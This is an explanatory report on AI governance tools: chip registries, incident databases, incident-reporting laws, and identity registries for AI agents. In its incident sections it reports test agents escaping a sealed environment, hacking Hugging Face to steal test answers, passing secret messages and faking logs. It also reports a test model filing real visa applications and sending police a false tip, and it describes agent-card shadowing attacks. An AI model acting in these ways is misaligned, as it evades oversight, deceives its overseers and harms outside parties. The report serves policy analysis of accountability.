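A registry that depends on Western designers and Taiwanese factories would not cover chips that China makes for itself. Analysts disagree about how far behind Chinese manufacturing is. Some analysts in Ansari's survey put it generations behind in crucial equipment, while another says Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Strict controls may also speed up China's progress by giving its companies more reason to buy domestic chips. The Chinese government has denounced the three bills as a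 threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Shavit's original plan avoids this gap by having an international body run the registry, with monitors in every country's chip factories. China would have to admit the monitors, and would presumably demand the same access to American data centres. The Chip Security Act aims only to keep American chips from reaching prohibited users, so it does not need China's consent, but it cannot be used to find out what China is building with its own chips.

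Both approaches face a time constraint. The survey cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips. A plain registry of serial numbers and owners could start much sooner.

### From training to use

Chip registries are most informative when dangerous capabilities require a large cluster in one place. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that these capabilities are coming to depend less on such clusters, as models gain more of their capability from computation during use and developers shrink some models to run on consumer hardware. Cloud providers would also find it harder to check the people who use models than those who train them, because a training customer books thousands of chips for weeks, while users send huge numbers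 of small requests, often automatically.

Training itself may also spread across many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters using computers on different continents connected by ordinary internet links. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can reach that scale.

A registry entry stays valid whether the chip is used to train a model or to run one. Running millions of copies of an advanced model still takes a great many chips, so the registry could continue to show who is able to run AI on a large scale. It would reveal much less about someone who runs a single dangerous model on a few chips, or on a gaming computer that was never registered.

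## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

A chip registry can show who is able to run powerful AI but not what the AI has done, which incident registries are meant to record. Volunteers and international organisations have compiled incident registries from news reports for several years. California and the EU now also require AI companies to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will from 2027. These duties are narrow. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of a sealed environment and hacked another company, and California officials later said the state's law had not required OpenAI to report it.

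### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document for editors to review. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. An event doesn't count if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, such as when a company's AI project leaks employee data because of an ordinary password failure.

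The database also needs a rule for what counts as near harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, the event counts because something outside the system prevented an injury. The event usually does not count if the robot detects its own fault and stops.

Editors tag each incident with the system involved, who developed it, who used it and who was harmed. They don't investigate whether the allegations are true, so many titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly". Researchers at MIT then use a language model to sort the incidents by type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository cautions that the model's output depends on what people happen to submit.

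The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically instead of relying on submissions. Software scans the world's news, groups articles about the same event and picks out those that involve AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says its supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page mentions 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. A second program classifies each incident by country, industry, severity and kind of harm.

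The monitor takes its definition of an incident from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). As beSpacific quotes it, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be disrupted infrastructure or violated rights. The monitor also tracks "hazards", which are events that could have led to such harm.

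AIAAIC is a public spreadsheet started in 2019 by the communications consultant Charlie Pownall and maintained by volunteers. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and includes controversies in which nobody has yet shown harm.

These differences greatly affect the totals. The 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a widely quoted annual report, used AIAAIC's figures and gave 260 incidents and controversies for 2021. The 2024 edition switched to the AI Incident Database and gave 123 incidents for 2023. A reader comparing the two could have concluded that AI had become much safer. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that even a single database's past totals change, because editors keep adding old incidents.

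The size of a database also depends on whether the count covers incidents or documents. The AI Incident Database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025, but undated slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, give a count of 6,173 "incident reports", which are the articles and other documents attached to incidents.

### One crash in three databases

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash produced news for more than five years, as federal investigators published their findings in 2019, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

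The AI Incident Database lists the crash as incident 4. Under the editors' rules, an article about the guilty plea counts as another report on that incident, which is dated to the day of the crash. AIAAIC also has one entry for the crash, but its spreadsheet has columns for matters that are secondary in the other two, such as what the operator failed to disclose.

The OECD's monitor has to make the same judgement with software, which groups articles that describe the same event. A 2023 court hearing about a 2018 crash is in one sense a separate event, and if the software groups the articles separately, it counts one death as two incidents. An editor could easily spot the mistake, but no team of editors could read 150,000 articles a day.

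### What press counts leave out

Newspapers can report only the incidents they hear about. A deepfake of a president is public by nature, but a bank customer refused a loan by a faulty program may never learn that AI was involved. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reported that only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database happened before the AI system was released.

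That figure looks much too low after 2026, when several of the best-known incidents involved models still in testing. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them undisclosed. Many will turn out to be trivial, but if even one in a hundred were genuine, there would be hundreds of incidents, compared with the thousand or so that the AI Incident Database had collected by 2025.

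One also cannot judge risk from a count of incidents without knowing how much people used the technology. Suppose newspapers report 200 incidents with AI assistants in a year when people hold 100 million conversations with them, and 400 the next year, when people hold 500 million. Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2 per million conversations to 0.8.

The true rate may have fallen further. If journalists noticed a tenth of all incidents in the first year and a fifth in the second, there were 2,000 incidents each year, and the rate fell from 20 per million to 4. It could equally have risen if journalists had lost interest. Aviation avoids part of this problem because airlines know how far they fly. According to the AI Incident Database, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI companies know how many conversations their products handle, but do not have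 to publish the number alongside their incidents.

### What companies must report

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, since a company often knows about an incident long before a journalist does. Illinois has passed a law that covers the same incidents as California's and takes effect in 2027. The duties in California, New York and the EU compare as follows:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
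|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar agencies in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation, for large developers | A yearly summary without names |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state's new AI office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Annual reports by DIGIT |
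| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for major infrastructure failures or widespread violations | The national authority where it happened | Set mainly by each country | Nothing routinely |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing routinely |

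In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems apply in December 2027. For the largest models, the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer that signed it promises a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

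California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts AI incident reports from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A 2025 expert report for California had suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The first yearly summary of the reports, with names removed, is due from January 2027, but there are so few frontier developers that removing names may not do much to hide who reported what.

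### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, and that they left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

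An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Californian law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws copy the list. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or enormous damage, and nobody was hurt in the breach.

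The remaining kind is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model must have used deception against its own developer. The agents did get around restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena could not tell from what was public in July whether they had tried to hide it. The faked logs, which came to light later, make this condition easier to meet.
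- It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to prove, because a theft of test answers is a long way from mass casualties.

A developer can hardly judge that last condition without a thorough investigation, which a report is meant to start. Arnold and Llerena would let loss of control or deception alone trigger a report, and would also cover security failures and unexpected capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. They want officials to be able to adjust the list as they learn which events matter. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after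 the hack*).

If a broader definition required a report for every odd action by a model, a small state office could receive thousands of them and miss the important one. Arnold and Llerena would handle this with a short first notice, details only after the emergency or on request, and periodic reports for less urgent events.

### What companies have filed

There is no public sign that any company has filed a critical safety incident report in California, but the reports are secret, so the public can't tell whether any have been filed. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

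Most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before that period began. In September it described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

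In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and went looking for the real one when the practice form failed to load.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says OpenAI has filed one report under the EU AI Act. But a European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed one about a later discovery, known as the "RubyGems" incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The same Euractiv article notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

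Lawyers also disagree about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that OpenAI had to report it but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more.

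The White House announced its own requirement on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure. Its AI task force said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately, but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an incident much more broadly than California does. Under it, an incident occurs whenever an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The breach and the visa applications would probably both qualify.

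The guidance also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. The faked logs at OpenAI show why this matters. DigiNotar's investigators also had trouble relying on the evidence, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held it. An AI agent that can edit its own log has similar control over the evidence.

### The FTC's subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests marketing material, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to question executives and to send demands to other AI organisations later. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

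The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised its products as safe while its own records described repeated escapes, the FTC could argue that the company had misled customers.

The subpoenas suggest that existing reports give federal regulators too little information. No reporting law names the FTC as a recipient, and a Californian report need contain little more than a date and a short description. The FTC can obtain far more by subpoena, but only from a company it already suspects, and usually long after the event. The subpoenas to these two companies do not show that either broke a reporting law.

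### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation faced the problem of unreported near misses half a century ago. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

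The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake sends NASA a description. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and return a stamped strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. They then remove identifying details before the report enters a public database.

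If the FAA later discovers the mistake by other means, it may record a violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the mistake was unintentional
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the past five years
- they sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of learning about it.

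NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year. NASA alerts the FAA, airports or manufacturers to hazards such as a confusing runway sign, but it cannot order them to act. It warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem does not show how often it occurs.

### Public crash reports from automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, and the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA publishes the reports. Companies at first had one day to report a serious crash, and have had five since a change in 2025. They risk fines of more than $27,000 a day if they don't comply.

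In NHTSA's first release of crash data, which covered about ten months, companies reported 130 crashes of self-driving cars and 392 of cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also had no figures for how far each company's cars had driven with the system on, so the counts did not show whose cars were the most dangerous. The company with the best monitoring looked worst, and the same could happen to an AI developer that searches its logs thoroughly.

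Other gaps have appeared since. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential, and Tesla has generally done so. In 2025 the regulator began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

A false incident report can be worse than a late one. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Video from the car contradicted Cruise's account, but few incidents with AI agents leave evidence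 so easy to understand.

### Publicity and candour

An honest incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies have reason to worry about this. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, a public interest group had sued the company over the Hugging Face breach, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court for an injunction, citing press reports of further incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought in November against five AI developers, opens with a list of such incidents.

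In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. NASA offers similar protection, but two differences make its approach harder to copy for AI. NASA protects individuals who report their own mistakes, while the airline remains responsible for its safety. Protecting an AI company would cover the organization that chose the safeguards and profits from spending less on them. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about an escaped frontier model.

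A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, gives a company little reason to search its logs quickly. In July, one of Anthropic's test models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were told in early October. Under such a deadline, this would count as a fairly prompt report, although the police had been holding the false tip for more than two months. Protection from penalties could depend on adequate monitoring as well as prompt reporting.

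Confidentiality makes the most sense for near misses and for technical details that could help an attacker. It is harder to justify when outsiders have suffered harm, because they need to know what happened to protect themselves. Hugging Face made its announcement before OpenAI did, and a purely confidential system would have had to rely on OpenAI alone.

### From a report to a recall

Incident reports helped lead to a repair at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after learning of 22 incidents, some of them through the mandatory reports. In many of these, Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers that a competent driver would have avoided. The collisions were minor and none would have justified a recall alone, but together they pointed to a single software fault. Waymo corrected the fault by updating 1,212 cars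 remotely before formally recalling them in May 2025.

The process depended on a regulator that could compare reports, demand more information and order a recall if the company refused to act. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to withdraw a model, so a report to the office can lead to a restriction only if another body acts on it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, test a model and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict it or take it off the market.

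A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers faster than Waymo updated its cars, but it must first know which version caused the incident. The AI Incident Database often records only a product's name, because that is all the newspapers print. A mandatory report could identify the exact version by its hash.

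## Registries and identifiers for AI agents

When an AI agent asks a hotel for a room or a bank for a transfer, the business needs to know whose agent it is, what it has authority to do, and who will pay if something goes wrong. Often the business cannot tell that the visitor is an agent. Several registries for agents have opened since 2025, but most help people find useful agents and do little to hold anyone responsible for harmful ones. Some websites have begun to check digital signatures that show which company an automated visitor comes from.

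### What counts as one agent

Unlike a car, which lasts for years, an AI agent may exist for only a few seconds. Suppose a travel company uses one model to serve 5,000 customers at once, each through a separate copy with its own instructions and conversation. If a malicious web page tricks one copy into sending out a customer's card details, the other 4,999 may still be working properly. A registry that listed only the model would have no separate entry for the hijacked copy, and revoking the model's entry would stop all 5,000.

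*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747. An agent's identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It could link to test results, past incidents and the name of the company that runs the agent.

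Even an instance is hard to define. Under this definition, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new session and continue the same work under a new identifier. Someone can combine instances run by two companies into a third system that neither company can see. Agents also create helper agents, and Chan and colleagues want each helper's identifier to link back to its parent's.

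A company that has 10,000 copies of an agent running at all times, each lasting one minute, creates 14.4 million instances a day. A workable system would therefore register the company and its product once, then let software issue an identifier to each instance.

### Five designs

Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compare five registry designs in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*. Their own teams are building two of them, the AGNTCY directory and the NANDA Index.

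- The MCP Registry lists programs that give agents access to tools such as calendars and databases. It therefore covers what agents use, not the agents themselves. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting the two.
- A2A is a protocol that lets agents work together, which Google published in April 2025. An agent's operator describes its skills in an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on the operator's website, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.
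- AGNTCY offers open-source software for a network of linked directories, described in AGNTCY (2026).
- Microsoft Entra Agent ID lets a company manage the agents in its own systems. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026).
- The NANDA Index, based at MIT, would link each agent's identifier to signed documents about the agent.

| Design | Who may make an entry | What the design verifies | How an entry ends |
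|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account or web domain | That the publisher controls the account or domain | Maintainers mark it "deleted" |
| A2A agent cards | Anyone with a website | That the card came from that site and, if signed, that nobody has altered it | The operator changes or removes the file |
| AGNTCY | Anyone who runs a directory, or an organisation with an account on the hosted one | That the record is unaltered and the named owner has signed for it | The owner deletes it from the hosted directory, though copies may remain elsewhere |
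| Entra Agent ID | A company's authorised staff, or Microsoft's tools automatically | That the agent has an identity in the company's system | An administrator disables the agent |
| NANDA Index | Companies, governments and individuals | Signatures on the entry and on claims about the agent | The issuer revokes the agent's credentials or lets them expire |

The MCP Registry is the most permissive. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its entries. The maintainers remove malware, spam and illegal or broken programs, but keep programs with known security flaws. A deleted entry usually stays readable with a new label, so deletion protects only people whose software checks the label. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

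Nobody can revoke an A2A card centrally, because the protocol has no standard registry. Others may build catalogues of cards, as API Evangelist (2026) has done, but removing a card from a catalogue doesn't remove it from the operator's website. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. Clients can detect an altered card by checking its signature, but they still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

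Entra has the strongest power to revoke agents because its agents need tokens from Microsoft to reach a company's data. Disabling an agent stops it from getting new tokens. An administrator can also disable a "blueprint", the template for a class of agents, which Microsoft says instantly shuts down every agent made from it. A service that doesn't check back with Microsoft might still accept an old token until it expires. Entra also names a sponsor who is accountable for each agent's purpose, but that person answers to the company, not to outsiders whom the agent harms.

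### Signed web requests

A robots.txt file can refuse a bot by name, but any bot can give a false name. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature that an impostor cannot produce. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. A signed visit works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
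2. Before each request, the agent's software lists the site it is about to visit, the operator's address and the time at which the signature expires. It signs this list with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
3. The website fetches the public key from the operator's address, or uses a saved copy.
4. The website checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, whoever made the signature holds the operator's private key.
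5. The website decides whether to admit the agent.

Because the signature names the site, a dishonest shop cannot reuse it to access a bank's site. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, according to Crawlbase, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*. The shorter limit is safer because it leaves less time to misuse a captured signature. In an example published by Noqta, the signature covers the site's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired.

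A valid signature from ChatGPT's agent shows that the request came from OpenAI's systems, but not which customer sent the agent or whether that customer agreed to a purchase. Signatures on phone calls have a similar limit. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which operators would also state who they are, what their agent is for and how often it will make requests, but they would write these descriptions themselves.

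Large companies have taken up the method quickly. Cloudflare built signatures into its programme for approved bots in July 2025. Amazon's web firewall began checking them that November and admits verified agents by default. BrainCap's *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic* (2026) lists Amazon, Akamai and OpenAI among the supporters in August 2026. These companies' services protect many websites, whose owners can check signatures without writing software. However, the method was still a draft in September, and it is unclear what share of bot requests carry a signature.

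### Holding someone responsible

A registry meant to hold someone responsible for AI agents has to include even those whose owners would prefer to stay out. A directory of useful agents is easier to fill because a listing brings in business. The registry must also link each agent to a person or company that a court can reach, and somebody has to turn away unlisted agents. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) finds that A2A, AGNTCY and NANDA all leave the enforcement of rules to other systems.

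Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could require an identifier before an agent makes a large transfer, and phone companies could require one before it makes calls. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates helper agents through several AI companies. The phone company stores each helper's identifier with its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and get the user's name from the company that runs that agent. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often trace the agents through their internet addresses anyway, so identifiers might only save time. They recommend limited trials and would let agents without identifiers keep using services.

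Identifying an AI agent's user does not settle who is liable for harm the agent causes. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. This rule is simple for victims, but courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent. The law also usually binds people only to what their representatives do within their real or apparent authority. If someone tells an agent to "go make $1 million" and it commits fraud, the user can argue that the instruction did not authorise fraud. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to need new liability rules.

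A registry could prevent some of these disputes by recording an agent's limits in advance. If the entry says that an agent may spend up to $500, a shop that accepts its order for $5,000 had notice of the limit. In Blycha and colleagues' design, registration links each agent to legal documents that define its authority and are signed by the responsible person. They also describe Werbach's plan for two levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent only an identifier, while standard registration would record its function, data access, degree of autonomy and responsible company, and give that company legal protections in return.

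The other arrangement would make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, so that people could sue it directly. The agent would need assets that a court could seize. Otherwise an owner could give an agent $100, let it run up debts of $1 million and lose only the $100. Compulsory insurance, like car insurance, would reduce this risk.

Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a registry should keep records of misconduct. A lasting record lets others avoid an agent that cheats, but a permanent ban for one accidental breach of contract may be too harsh. They warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records. Keeping the records in a tamper-evident log outside the agents' control, like the Merkle logs used for web certificates, would make this much harder.

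### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Suppose an online shop downloads the list of revoked agents at noon every day. If the registry operator revokes an agent at 12:01, the shop will accept its orders for another 23 hours and 59 minutes. For revocations at random times, the average delay is 12 hours.

The delay grows when software relies on a copy of a copy. Marketplaces are meant to copy the Model Context Protocol registry about once an hour, and other software is meant to read from the marketplaces. If that software also updates hourly, a removal can take about two hours to reach it. *AgentHub* therefore calls for a fixed limit on how long copies may take to reflect a change.

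More frequent checks shorten the delay but mean more work for the registry. The table assumes that a million shops use the registry, each shop receives 1,000 orders a day from agents, and the revoked agent places ten orders a second.

| When each shop checks | Longest delay | Orders the revoked agent can still place | Queries to the registry per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 24 hours | 864,000 | 1 million |
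| Once an hour | 1 hour | 36,000 | 24 million |
| Once a minute | 1 minute | 600 | 1.44 billion |
| At every order | Almost none | Almost none | 1 billion |

Shops can download only the changes, so the amount of data need not grow as fast as the number of queries. If the operator revokes 10,000 agents a day and each identifier takes up 32 bytes, a shop downloads about 320 kilobytes of identifiers a day, no matter how often it checks.

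A registry could answer a billion queries a day. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free web certificates, answered about 340 billion queries a month in early 2025 from browsers and other software checking whether certificates were still valid. It closed the service that August, mainly because each query could reveal which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Live checks on agents would reveal at least as much. The registry operator could see, for example, that someone's agent had contacted a cancer clinic and then a life insurer. If a shop instead downloads the whole list, the operator does not learn which agents the shop deals with.

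Short-lived credentials avoid most of this trade-off. The agent collects a new signed pass from the operator every five minutes and shows it to each shop, which can check the signature without contacting the registry. A revoked agent gets no new pass, so it can place at most 3,000 more orders at ten a second. A million agents running all day would request 288 million passes, and the operator would know that they were active but not whom they were dealing with. If the operator went offline for more than five minutes, however, every agent would have to stop.

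NANDA's design uses credentials of this kind, and Singh and colleagues say it can also spread news of a revocation in under a second, though this is a design figure and not a measured result. A business can match the check to the risk, for example by making a live query before a $10,000 transfer and using an hourly list for restaurant bookings.

Revoking one agent does not stop the helpers it has created, especially if other companies run them, so the registry would have to follow the links between identifiers and revoke the helpers as well. Revocation also does not stop the user from starting a new agent a minute later. In serious cases, the operator would have to block the user or company behind the agent.

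### False identities and privacy

Proof that someone controls an account is weak evidence of identity when accounts are free. An attacker could open thousands of accounts, register an agent under each and abandon any that gets a bad record. A refundable $5 deposit would be a small burden for an honest user, but an attacker with a million false identities would have to tie up $5 million. The deposit should apply to each responsible person, because applying it to each instance would penalise lawful businesses that run many short-lived agents.

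Criminals can also steal a genuine identifier. Chan and colleagues warn that victims may face false accusations and lack the expertise to show that the system was at fault. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

An identifier can compromise privacy even if it contains no name. Businesses that see the same identifier can combine their records of what the agent did, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to pick out particular agents and trick them into handing over information or money. The company that runs the agent could keep the user's name secret unless a court ordered its release. Giving the agent a different identifier for each website would protect privacy further, but then a shop could not see that the agent had cheated another shop.

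### Control by a few companies

Anyone with a web domain can sign requests, but websites that use the default settings of Cloudflare or Amazon let those companies decide which agents can access them. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, so companies with a large stake in web traffic are writing the standard. Amazon and Google have agents of their own, which gives them a reason to make entry harder for competitors. *AgentHub* warns that agent registries could become closed systems controlled by a few vendors, and suggests public logs of decisions to admit or revoke agents.

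People who run agents on their own computers could lose access to websites if those sites demanded identifiers that only large companies issue. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers through a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. NANDA's developers plan to spread control of their index by hosting it at 15 universities.

### Agents that never register

An agent that works through its user's web browser can look like a person. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Websites could limit how quickly unidentified visitors can act, as Chan and colleagues propose, but a limit strict enough to hinder agents might also annoy human customers.

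Strict rules can also lead teams to run agents outside a registry. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns administrators that if they block agent identities, teams may run agents under ordinary software accounts, which makes the agents harder to recognise. Refusing unregistered agents is most practical for services such as banks, which already have to identify their customers. It does not stop an agent that breaks in, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face.

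### Standards and law

Governments are at an early stage in identifying AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too soon to say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a project to apply existing methods of identification and authorisation to agents inside companies. This work is voluntary and does not create a public registry.

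No major jurisdiction appears to require the registration of AI agents in general. Blycha and colleagues call the EU's database of high-risk systems a first step, but it will cover an agent only if the agent serves one of the listed purposes, such as recruitment. The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that people who know this may still not know which system it is.

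Contract law already provides for software agents. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A seller can therefore hold a buyer to an agent's order, but still has to find out who the buyer is.
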